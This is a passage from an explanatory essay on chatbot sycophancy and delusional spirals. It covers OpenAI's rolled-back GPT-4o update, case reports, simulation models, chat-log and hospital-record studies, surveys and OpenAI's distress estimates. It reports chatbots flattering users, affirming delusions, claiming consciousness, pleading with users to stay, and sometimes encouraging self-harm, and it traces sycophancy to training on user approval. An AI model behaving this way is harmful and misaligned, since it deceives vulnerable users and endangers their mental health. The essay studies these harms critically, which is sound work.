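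OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, despite a few people's unease, and later called this "the wrong call". The trial with users was a poor check on this fault because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal. A model that has learned to please people will do well in a trial that measures whether they are pleased. The safety tests that could block a release included questions about suicide and health, but they mostly concerned harm by a malicious user, so a user whom the model agreed with too readily would not have looked like a threat.

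The company watched the new version for two days and by Sunday, April 27, saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI called this account of the cause of sycophancy an early assessment, and it did not publish an experiment that retrained the model without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed. Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, has warned that AI companies in general are more inclined to publish material that "reflect[s] positively upon the company", in a passage that Santa Clara University quotes. His warning applies less to this post than to most, because much of the post is an admission of error.

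The model was sycophantic before the update and remained so after the rollback. Adam Raine died two weeks before the update, so it cannot have shaped his conversations. OpenAI described the restored version only as more balanced, and its staff had already been discussing the model's sycophancy.

### From a first question to a fixed belief

Many of these conversations start with ordinary requests. According to a clinical review, *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, people often begin by using a chatbot for work, study or entertainment, come to trust it because it is useful, and then move on to personal, philosophical or health-related subjects. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who started using a chatbot for office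 tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe.

In 2025, Allan Brooks came to believe during conversations with ChatGPT that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues report in *The Rise of "AI Psychosis"* that he had no psychiatric history. Augustin and colleagues cite a press report about a 47-year-old man, evidently Brooks, who had no previous mental illness and talked with the chatbot for more than 300 hours. Brooks had doubts and sought reassurance more than 50 times, once asking whether ChatGPT was just hyping him up, but it kept reassuring him.

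Each time, Brooks sensibly sought a second opinion on his surprising idea, but he asked the same chatbot whose opinion was in doubt. If it had been praising his work because it tends to produce praise, it would also tend to say that the praise was sincere. Its fiftieth reassurance was no better evidence than its first, although he may reasonably have felt that his idea had by then passed 50 checks.

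A chatbot can also go beyond agreeing with a user and give them new things to investigate. Augustin and colleagues describe press reports of a man who asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt for Chinese food. It praised his eye and said the receipt needed a "full forensic-textual glyph analysis". It then claimed to find references to his mother, a former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol.

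The same man's mother got angry when he switched off a printer they shared. The chatbot reportedly suggested that her reaction fit someone "protecting a surveillance asset". If he believed this, anything she said to correct him would have looked like more evidence against her. Reporters chose these extracts because they are striking, so they show what a chatbot can produce but not what it usually produces.

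Augustin and colleagues cite studies that support both halves of the loop. One suggests that models agree more when users state a belief with greater certainty and in the first person. Another offers preliminary evidence that sycophantic replies make people more certain. Together, these results would mean that a user who returns with more conviction gets more agreement, which strengthens his conviction again. But this is an inference, because each study examined only one part of the process.

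The conversation history makes the loop harder to leave. Once the user and the chatbot have discussed a theory for weeks, a reply that treats it as nonsense would clash with the earlier replies. Starting a new chat may not help if the product keeps notes on earlier ones. OpenAI saw some cases in which this kind of memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation grows longer.

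Meanwhile, the user may be talking less to other people. Torres cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tests models with scripted conversations in which the user withdraws from outside views in the seventh to ninth messages and treats the chatbot as his only confidant. In the last three messages, he proposes to act on his delusion. The script expresses a theory of how delusions develop rather than recording an actual case. Dohnány and colleagues suggest a simpler reason why people with social anxiety might withdraw: a chatbot can't reject them and makes no demands of its own. A person who avoids others for that reason loses the chance to hear from them that he is mistaken, even if the chatbot never criticizes his friends.

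People can deepen each other's despair in much the same way. Psychologists call it co-rumination when teenage friends repeatedly validate each other's negative thoughts, and Chandra and colleagues note that it leads to more anxiety and depression. But the friends eventually have to stop talking and go home, and one may be in a better mood the next day.

### What ten agreements are worth

The loop does not require the user to be stupid or ill. Suppose a man thinks his new theory has a 10% chance of being right. He asks a chatbot, and it agrees with the theory. He trusts the chatbot modestly, assuming it is 1.5 times as likely to agree with a true theory as with a false one.

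Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is easiest to apply with odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Each agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5:

odds after *n* agreements = (1/9) × 1.5ⁿ

His belief rises to about 14% after one agreement, 46% after five, 86% after ten, and 99% after 17.

His arithmetic is correct, but it may rest on a false assumption. If the chatbot agrees with every theory, it is as likely to agree with a false one as with a true one. The right multiplier is then 1, and his belief should stay at 10% however many times the chatbot agrees. Even if the chatbot's agreement were somewhat informative, he should not count ten agreements as ten separate pieces of evidence if they all rest on the same few pages of his own notes.

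Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out whether a perfectly rational user would notice the problem and adjust. The user in the model wants to know whether a claim is true, such as the claim that vaccines are safe, and starts by giving it a 50% chance. In each round she states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing the other way, so a single piece shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5, as in the example above. The chatbot reports one piece to her, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

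An impartial reply contains one of the two pieces, chosen at random. A sycophantic reply contains whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, made up if necessary. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

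The first simulated user does not know that chatbots can be sycophantic. To become 99% certain of the falsehood, she needs to receive 12 more misleading reports than correct ones, because 99% certainty means odds of 99 to 1 and 1.5¹² is the first power of 1.5 above 99. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this is no more than (2/3)¹², or less than 1%, however long she talks, by a standard result about random walks. When every reply is sycophantic, about half the simulated users end up certain of the falsehood. The chatbot supports whichever opinion a user states, which makes her more likely to state it again, and the truth has no influence on the outcome. Even when only a tenth of replies are sycophantic, spirals are significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

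In the model, the sycophantic chatbot only validates the user's latest message. Her certainty is a by-product, since the chatbot has no goal of convincing her of anything. Chandra and colleagues also tried a chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of her opinion. It caused spirals too, but fewer at every level, so agreement adds a danger beyond that of false information.

They then tested two remedies. The first barred the chatbot from making things up but still let it choose which true piece of evidence to report. This reduced spirals but did not prevent them. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence to choose from, and each points the wrong way 40% of the time. When a user states the false opinion, a fully sycophantic chatbot reports a true but misleading fact whenever at least one piece points the wrong way, which happens in 64% of rounds (1 − (3/5)²). An impartial chatbot does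 so in 40% of rounds. The user can therefore become certain of the false opinion even though everything she has heard is accurate.

The second remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic, so that she estimates how sycophantic it is during the conversation. She did much better than an unwarned user, but spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above that range they became rarer, because constant flattery is easier to detect. When the two remedies were combined, a chatbot that only selected true facts misled the warned user more often than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect. Chandra and colleagues cite a rough estimate that current models are sycophantic in 50% to 70% of replies. At that rate, a warned user would be starting to detect invented evidence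 but could still be misled by selected facts.

Brooks and Torres both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but continued to spiral. This fits the model, but wishful thinking or exhaustion could also explain it.

Chandra and colleagues say that an ideal reasoner sets an upper limit on how well real people can resist a sycophantic chatbot. That seems true only within the model, where the user has no other source of information. She can't look up a study, sleep on it or ask her sister. Someone who reasons less well but has a skeptical sister may do better than a perfect reasoner who talks only to the chatbot. The simulations show that sycophancy can make even a perfect reasoner certain of something false if nothing else corrects her. They don't show how often this happens to real people, and they apply less clearly to moods because they concern a question with a true answer.

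### Two accounts of the spiral

The model leaves out most of what happens between a person and a chatbot, which two groups of researchers have tried to describe. Dohnány and colleagues, several of whom work in psychiatry at Oxford, call the process "bidirectional belief amplification". The user's beliefs change the chatbot's replies through the conversation history, and the replies change the user's beliefs. This can strengthen both the delusion and the user's feeling that the chatbot is a friend who understands. That feeling makes it harder to doubt what the chatbot says about the delusion.

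They tested the idea with simulated conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot. The simulated user had one of several levels of paranoia and always began by saying that colleagues had left it out of a team lunch. The simulated chatbot had one of six personas, some of which reinforced paranoia while others were inquisitive. Another copy of the model scored each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations of ten turns each, more paranoia in one speaker's message predicted more in the other's next message. The user affected the chatbot somewhat more (a coefficient of 0.45) than the chatbot affected the user (0.37).

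The first result is more useful because it concerns how a chatbot responds, and the responses came from a real chatbot. The second depends on whether GPT-4o-mini, imitating a paranoid person, reacts as a paranoid person would, a limit that Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge. They also instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, reasoning that long conversations might plausibly produce such a persona. The simulation therefore shows what follows once a chatbot behaves that way, but not that an ordinary conversation would make it do so.

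Augustin and colleagues call their account the "amplification spiral", a phrase that they took from people who had been through one. They say less about the user's biases and more about the chatbot, and they separate three of its tendencies:

- Linguistic alignment, in which the chatbot copies the user's words and sentence patterns.
- Hyperpersonalized generation, in which it produces new material from the user's own ideas and history, as it did with the receipt.
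- Sycophancy, in which it validates the user and doesn't challenge him.

This separation is useful because the three could need different remedies. A chatbot trained to flatter less might still use the user's private vocabulary and extend his theory for another hundred pages. There is some evidence for each tendency. For example, a comparison of 16 language models found that they adapted to the style of the person they were talking to. But nobody has shown that closer imitation makes delusions more likely, or that the three tendencies together do more harm than sycophancy alone, which Augustin and colleagues think may matter most.

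As Augustin and colleagues say, the two accounts are compatible, but they differ over the comparison to *folie à deux*, psychiatrists' term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Dohnány and colleagues use the term in their title, although they say they make no claim about what a chatbot believes. Augustin and colleagues accept it only as a metaphor. In the classic condition, a dominant partner passes an existing delusion to the other, whereas a chatbot has no delusion to pass on. The distinction matters for treatment. Separating the user from the chatbot might be the obvious treatment if the chatbot were like a deluded partner, but if the delusion grows because nobody contradicts it, the user also needs people who will.

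Augustin and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of case. In the first, the chatbot amplifies an illness the user already has. Known features of psychosis, such as a tendency to jump to conclusions on little evidence, help explain why the user is easily convinced. In the second, a previously healthy person develops a new false belief. Augustin and colleagues think conspiracy theories and cults are a better comparison for these cases than schizophrenia. Brooks, who had no psychiatric history, seems closer to the second kind.

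Both accounts lack proof that a chatbot caused anyone's delusion, and Augustin and colleagues write that no reported case has established this. The chatbot may have triggered the delusion, made it worse, or simply been what someone already falling ill talked to.

### Designs that keep people talking

Sycophancy can arise from ratings without anyone planning it, but other chatbot features are easier to trace to a decision. Dohnány and colleagues use the term "companionship-reinforcing behaviours" for whatever encourages a user to bond with a chatbot. These include sycophancy, human-like features, replies that reinforce the user's isolation, and attempts to prolong a conversation after the chatbot has answered the question. The researchers regard the balance between such behavior and, for example, reminders to talk to other people as partly a design choice, which companies make under commercial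 pressure to increase engagement.

Role-play is one example. A general assistant begins each chat as a polite helper, and the user may gradually draw it into another role without meaning to. On a companion app, the company or another user has usually written the role in advance. A good reply is then one that fits the role. When Sewell Setzer told the Daenerys Character that his world was cruel, a declaration of love was good role-play, and sending him to a counselor would have been poor role-play. A persona can do harm just by staying in character, even if it doesn't flatter the user's opinions.

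General assistants can also simulate affection. Augustin and colleagues describe a press report about a man who talked to Google's Gemini by voice and regarded it as his romantic partner, Xia. When he wrote in a panic that he couldn't reach her, the chatbot answered in short sentences instead of its usual long replies: "I am right here" and "You are not alone in this". This was well-judged comfort, but it also confirmed the belief that had caused his panic, that Xia existed and could be lost and found again.

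Augustin and colleagues point out that people eventually tire of a conversation or get irritated, while a chatbot can continue exploring a worrying thought indefinitely. Chatbot conversations therefore lack an ordinary reason to end, even if nobody designed the product to keep users talking. Some replies also discourage the user from leaving, as the Daenerys Character's plea to Setzer to stay faithful may have done.

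It is unclear how much a chatbot's affection contributes to delusions. Dohnány and colleagues, whose account relies heavily on affection, admit that direct evidence is limited. They cite a study in which people's answers to general knowledge questions shifted more if they thought the chatbot was intelligent, while thinking it was conscious made less difference. A chatbot's apparent expertise may therefore matter more than its warmth to a man with a theory about physics. Warmth probably matters more to someone who is lonely or in despair, though the study did not test this.

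Spending long hours with a chatbot may also be harmful in itself. *Playing with the dials of belief*, a paper on how chatbots affect what people believe, mentions cases in which compulsive use did more damage than any false belief. In these cases, a person worked with a chatbot on a project that mattered greatly to them, and their mood soared while their eating, sleep and friendships suffered. Some of these people had no clearly delusional ideas. A chatbot could cause this kind of harm even if all its replies were accurate.

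A transcript rarely reveals which of these features a company intended. A chatbot may beg a user to stay because engineers rewarded long conversations, as the makers of XiaoIce did, because raters liked affectionate replies, or because lovers in its training texts say such things. Only the first cause would resemble the retained feature among the six test cases. Hours of use are just as hard to interpret. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* notes that an existing psychiatric vulnerability may lead to intensive chatbot use, which then makes the illness worse. If a man who talks to a chatbot until dawn seems to be losing his grip on reality, lack of sleep may be the cause, or an existing illness may be keeping him awake.

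## What is known about harm to real users

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, warned in an August 2023 editorial that chatbots could endanger people prone to delusions. The university's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* quotes him as calling this a "gut feeling". For the next two years, nearly all the evidence came from news reports and online forums. Researchers have since read users' chat logs, collected accounts from families, searched hospital records, surveyed young adults and run a large experiment. These studies give good evidence that chatbots sometimes encourage delusions, and less often self-harm, in people who later report harm. Researchers don't know how often this happens, or how many of these people would have stayed well without the chatbot.

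### What harmed users' chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose families reported it. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Some participants answered a public call for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line Project, a Canadian support group for people who report emotional harm from AI. All 19 logs contain delusions because the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of them.

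There were too many messages to label by hand, so the team defined 28 features, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be conscious, and had Google's Gemini model look for each one. When they compared 560 of its decisions with their own, Gemini matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Corrected for chance agreement, Gemini scored 0.57, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The human raters did only slightly better among themselves, at 0.61. For one feature, whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, Gemini scored only 0.08.

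For the most sensitive labels, two researchers reread every message that Gemini had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed the label for 69 of the 81 messages marked as suicidal, but for only 82 of the 133 marked as violent.

Moore and colleagues found that chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance in 37.5% of chatbot messages, and claimed or implied having feelings or consciousness in 21.2%. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages. The paper also classed more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, but that category included replies that summarized what the user had said to signal understanding, as any good listener does. The 37.5% figure is a better measure of flattery at the expense of truth.

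Romance and claims of consciousness tended to occur together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it in return within its next few messages, and 3.9 times more likely to present itself as sentient. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message. Moore and colleagues suspect that such replies from the chatbot keep people talking, but someone who has fallen in love would probably write a lot anyway. One participant began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a fictional character.

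When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot acknowledged their feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9% it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. These percentages are based on 69 messages, several of which may come from one person's crisis, so they could be quite different in another set of 19 logs. The results for violent thoughts are alarming but even less reliable, because the paper reports in one place that the chatbot encouraged such thoughts in 33.3% of cases and in another that it did so in 17%.

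One of the 19 participants died by suicide. The log records the chatbot's replies to that person, but it isn't enough to determine how much they contributed to the death.

In response to the study, OpenAI told the Financial Times that the researchers had studied a small group selected because its members had reported harm, and that the results did not reflect typical use or its newest models (Singh, *AI chatbots may mirror users' delusions in conversations, shows study*, Business Standard). The company had supported the work by providing access to its tools, but did not necessarily agree with the conclusions.

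The first objection is correct, and Moore and colleagues make the same point about their sample. Without logs from people who came to no harm, nobody can tell whether these replies are unusual. The second objection is weaker, because about 12% of the chats were with GPT-5, a later model, and the researchers found sycophancy and delusions there too, though they had too little data to compare the two models. OpenAI has the records that would show typical use. Moore and colleagues ask companies to give independent researchers anonymized data on such cases, including borderline ones.

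### What families and clinicians report

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a larger collection of cases, which the Human Line Project received through its online form between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and entries with too little detail, the researchers had 185 accounts, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Two raters with clinical experience read each account, and a third settled disagreements.

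The raters found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts. Fifty of these also described the chatbot validating the beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. More than half of all the accounts mentioned social isolation, a third mentioned a broken relationship, and a sixth mentioned a lost job. Eleven mentioned suicidal thoughts and four mentioned a death by suicide. Only eight described a recovery, though people who have recovered may have less reason to visit a support group's website.

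Morrin and colleagues call their findings an early safety signal and say the reports can't show how common such harm is or that chatbots caused it. Nobody verified the accounts or the diagnoses. The form also didn't ask about every outcome, so an account that doesn't mention validation isn't evidence that the chatbot behaved well. The raters found it hard to identify a delusion in a short description (a score of 0.52 on the same scale). Users and their relatives may also notice different things. Relatives reported a loss of insight much more often than users did, probably in part because people who have lost insight can't easily notice it.

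Most of the harms with a known date began between April and September 2025. That timing fits the sycophantic GPT-4o update and the introduction of memory between chats, both in April, but it could also simply reflect more people using chatbots. Press coverage might have added to the count by giving families a name for what they had seen.

This collection and the chat log study both recruited through the Human Line Project and may include some of the same people, so the collection doesn't independently confirm the chat log findings.

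Hospital records avoid that problem because the patients did not come forward to complain about AI. In *AI and mental health*, Petrova (2026) describes how Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region. The records contained more than ten million notes from September 2022 to June 2025. The researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings suggested by ChatGPT.

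Researchers found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently and agreed that 38 patients had experienced potentially harmful consequences from using chatbots. The main problem was delusions for 11 of these patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and eating disorders for five. Some of the patients with eating disorders used the chatbot to fixate on calories. Others among the 38 had mania or used a chatbot compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts.

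Dividing 38 by 54,000 does not give a rate of harm, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and the search could not find patients who never mentioned one. Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*, and he is probably right that many went unrecorded. But the count could also overstate the harm, since some of the 38 might have become just as ill without a chatbot. According to the release, potentially harmful entries became more frequent over time, which Østergaard attributes partly to greater awareness among staff.

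### Vulnerable users and heavy use

These three studies start from people who were already ill or who reported harm. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, instead surveyed young adults at varying risk of psychosis, a condition in which people lose touch with reality, for example through delusions or hallucinations. In July 2025 they recruited Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. They kept the answers of 952 people, 846 of whom had used generative AI. A screening questionnaire put 241 of those users at elevated risk. A high score means that a clinician would be more likely to find a real risk, but it is not a diagnosis.

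People with higher scores were no more likely to have tried AI, but those who had tried it used it more intensively. In the elevated-risk group, 22% used a chatbot several times a day, compared with 10% of the others. In the same group, 46.5% saw it as a therapist, compared with 22% of the others. The figures for romance were 6.6% and 2.6%.

The survey also asked about experiences resembling delusions. In the elevated-risk group, 17% agreed that AI gave them facts about how others were working to harm them, compared with 3% in the low-risk group. Similarly, 24% said that it helped them make sense of secret messages intended only for them, compared with 7%. Scores on these questions had a correlation of 0.40 with scores for psychosis risk.

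Part of that correlation is to be expected, because scores on a questionnaire about paranoia and one about paranoia involving AI should correlate to some extent. Buck and Maheux acknowledge that their measures may overlap. Some items also describe opinions that a person might hold without any delusion. Even in the low-risk group, nearly 15% agreed that AI systems are, at their core, an attempt by powerful people to control the world. Because the researchers questioned everyone only once, they can't tell whether AI use increased the symptoms, the symptoms increased AI use, or something else, such as loneliness, increased both. The survey does establish that the people most likely to be harmed by a sycophantic reply are also among those who see the most replies.

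OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomized trial to get better evidence of cause and effect (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and told them to talk about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

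Using the chatbot by voice at first seemed to limit loneliness and dependence better than using it by text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. People assigned to discuss personal subjects ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

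The researchers let participants choose how long to talk instead of randomizing it, and lonely people may choose to talk for longer, so the last result doesn't prove that chatbots make people lonely. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can compare kinds of chatbot use but can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one. It was not designed to detect delusions. It lasted four weeks, which is short compared with the median of 12 months' use among the accounts in Morrin and colleagues' collection that gave a duration.

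### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

Only a company can count distressed users across its whole service. OpenAI published estimates on October 27, 2025, with *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, an announcement of changes it had made to ChatGPT with help from more than 170 mental health experts. *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT's responses to mental health concerns*, a news report on Investing.com, gives three estimates, each as a share of weekly users. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* applies the first share to the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had claimed that month. Morrin and colleagues cite a later OpenAI figure of 900 million weekly users.

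| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People, out of 800 million | People, out of 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The last column is based on the assumption that the shares stayed the same as ChatGPT grew. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, and the company does not seem to have published newer estimates. Adding up the rows could count some people more than once, because one person can show several signs.

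A user who shows signs of suicidal planning may not have been harmed by ChatGPT. They may have felt suicidal for years and told the chatbot because it was available at three in the morning, and it may have helped them. Among 800 million people, many would have psychotic symptoms in any given week even without chatbots, and some would write about them elsewhere. News reports can also misdescribe what these users are doing. Windows Central wrote that 560,000 people were turning to ChatGPT for mental health help, but a person with mania may be asking it for help with a business plan.

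The estimates can also miss people. Many of Allan Brooks's messages about his supposed mathematical discovery may have looked like an enthusiastic amateur's, and someone else may hide suicidal thoughts behind a euphemism. Moore and colleagues revised their own tool many times, and they recommend caution about any such proportion based on automated labels. The weekly share is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of people harmed.

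OpenAI's estimates of how many users show these signs do not measure how many of them the chatbot made worse off than they would otherwise have been. If it made one in 100 of the 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania worse off, that would be 5,600 people in a week, while one in 10,000 would be 56.

### Cause, trigger, aggravation or theme

People often say a chatbot "caused" a psychosis when they mean something weaker. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports a classification in which AI can be a catalyst for new symptoms, an amplifier of early ones, a "co-author" of a harmful story, or the object of a delusion. When judging responsibility, it helps to ask what would have happened without the chatbot.

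| Role of the chatbot | What would have happened without it | What evidence would support this |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The person would probably not have become ill | More new illness among users than among similar people who don't use chatbots |
| Trigger | The person would have become ill later, or after some other strain | Illness that begins earlier among users but is not more common in the long run |
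| Aggravation | The person would have been ill anyway, but less severely or for less time | Symptoms that ease when the chatbot changes or its use stops |
| Theme | The illness would have taken much the same course, with a different subject | Similar severity among patients whose delusions don't involve AI |

These roles can overlap in a single illness. A chatbot might appear in a delusion first and then aggravate it by agreeing.

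People had delusions about technology long before chatbots. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 account of patients with schizophrenia who believed in an "influencing machine" with invisible wires running to the bed. A patient's belief that ChatGPT is conscious doesn't by itself show that ChatGPT made him ill, just as the earlier belief doesn't show that wires cause schizophrenia. But a chatbot, unlike a wire, can answer the patient. If it tells him for weeks that it is conscious, it plausibly strengthens his belief, and researchers can at least read what it wrote.

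*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* attributes one patient's episode primarily to drugs. The chatbot was one of several interacting factors that affected the patient's behavior, engagement with treatment and mental state. In the table's terms, it probably aggravated an illness that something else had started. Aggravation can still be serious, for example if a patient refuses treatment because the chatbot says he is well.

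New illness in a previously healthy person is harder to establish. Morrin and colleagues record a suspected first mental illness in 44.9% of their accounts and a worsening of an existing one in 11.4%. These figures are weak evidence that chatbots mostly harm people who were well. The two raters in each pair agreed poorly about whether an illness was new (a score of 0.35), probably because they had only a brief description written months later. Among the users who wrote for themselves, 54.7% reported a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 8.9% in the accounts by others. Relatives may not have known of a diagnosis or thought to mention it. An illness may also have been developing for months before anyone noticed.

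Buck and Maheux note that the early stage of schizophrenia typically occurs between the late teens and the mid-twenties, when people also use AI heavily. Some young people will therefore start using chatbots heavily and become psychotic in the same year by coincidence. The median age in the 185 accounts was 35, so this coincidence can't easily explain most of them. But these people may have had other illnesses, such as bipolar disorder, or older people may be more inclined to fill in a support group's form.

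Reverse causation is a problem throughout this evidence. If mania drives someone to use a chatbot heavily, a family that finds thousands of messages may mistake the symptom for the cause. Depression can also lead to heavier use, since people who withdraw from their friends have more time for a chatbot. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that problematic use correlates with mental health symptoms, but this correlation would appear whether the use or the symptoms came first.

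*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review like that of Augustin and colleagues, also finds no proof of causation in the existing reports. In *New research*, Østergaard concedes that a causal link is difficult to prove, but argues that researchers "know enough to say" that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness. The two positions are compatible. Using chatbots carefully places little burden on a patient with schizophrenia, so a doctor can sensibly advise it on weaker evidence than scientists would need to establish a cause.

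### What a control group would need

The hardest problem to fix afterwards is how the cases were selected. To learn whether chatbots make illness more likely, researchers need data on four groups: users who became ill, users who did not, non-users who became ill and non-users who did not. The chat logs and the Human Line Project's accounts cover only users who became ill. If researchers collected 185 accounts from people who became psychotic while regularly drinking coffee, they would also find isolation, lost jobs and broken relationships, even if coffee played no part in their illness.

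A good comparison would start with groups of people who are alike in age, previous illness, loneliness, drug use and sleep. It would measure their symptoms before any of them begin using a chatbot heavily, then follow them for months. Random assignment is the best way to make the groups alike, because it also balances factors that nobody measured.

Chatbots could cause serious harm that matters greatly to public health but is too rare to detect in any trial a university could afford. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three in 10,000 people develop a psychotic illness in a year and that heavy chatbot use raises this by half, to 4.5. In a trial the size of OpenAI's and MIT's, the expected number of new cases would be less than one. By a standard formula, researchers would need about 260,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Yet among 100 million heavy users,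 the same increase would mean 15,000 extra cases a year.

Trials could more easily study milder outcomes, such as how firmly people at higher risk hold an unusual belief. Researchers could assign volunteers to either an ordinary chatbot or one designed to question doubtful claims, with clinicians monitoring both groups. No ethics committee should let researchers assign a delusional patient to a chatbot built to flatter him. According to Petrova, Østergaard wants controlled experiments on how a chatbot's programmed behavior affects patients' symptoms, as well as detailed interviews with patients.

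A developer that gives a new feature to a random half of its users first can compare the two groups at no extra cost. OpenAI could have released memory between chats this way to find out whether it increased signs of psychosis. Hospitals could ask about chatbot use at every psychiatric intake, so that researchers would no longer depend on patients who happen to mention it. Neither method would show whether a chatbot made a particular person ill. Even if heavy use raised the risk by half, two-thirds of the heavy users who became ill would have become ill anyway, and a court could not tell from the average alone which ones they were.

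### Evidence that chatbots help

Many people use chatbots for comfort or advice, and some say that it saved them. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports estimates ranging from about 25% to 50% for the share of people who use chatbots for their mental health. The estimates come from studies of different populations, and some of these studies surveyed only chatbot users.

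For *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. Thirty of them, about 3%, reported that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. These users were lonelier than students generally are.

Their testimony deserves the same hearing and scrutiny as that of families who report harm. Each of the 30 people is claiming to know what would have happened without Replika. Suicidal thoughts often subside, and someone who was talking to a chatbot at the time may credit the chatbot. The survey had no control group. It also reached people who were still using Replika and were well enough to answer, but missed anyone who had left in distress or died. The Human Line Project's sample is skewed in the opposite direction. Replika's technology has also changed since the survey,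 so even a proven benefit might not apply to the current product.

Randomized trials provide stronger evidence for purpose-built therapy chatbots. Moore and colleagues cite a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers designed for treatment, in American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Symptoms fell significantly more among Therabot users than among people on a waiting list. This result matters where people wait months for a therapist, but it doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, or that a general assistant or a romantic companion would have the same effect. Østergaard says in Aarhus University's release that he is "not impressed by the trials conducted so far".

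The Danish records also contain signs of benefit. Petrova reports that 32 patients used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as for understanding their symptoms, informal talk therapy or company, compared with 38 patients with potential harm. The benefits can't be assumed to cancel out the harms, because the researchers inferred both from brief notes and a worsened psychosis matters more than learning about a diagnosis. Staff may also be more likely to write down a worrying conversation than a helpful one.

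A chatbot can help most of its users and still gravely harm a few. Suppose it slightly cheers up 99 people and convinces the hundredth that his family is spying on him. A trial that measured average mood would show a benefit, while the hundredth man's chat log might turn up in a collection like that of Moore and colleagues. Researchers therefore need to report who gets worse as well as whether the average improves.

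The best-supported claim about harm is that chatbots aggravate some existing delusions. Clinicians have seen patients in whom this appears to have happened, the logs contain replies affirming the delusions, and there is a plausible explanation of how such replies strengthen a belief. The claim that chatbots make healthy people ill is based on a much smaller number of detailed histories, such as those of Brooks and Eugene Torres, and on unverified family reports. In the logs, chatbots have sometimes encouraged people in crisis to harm themselves, but no study shows whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides.

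## Whether these harms are accidents

The argument for calling these harms accidents has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An accident is harm from system behavior that the designer did not intend.
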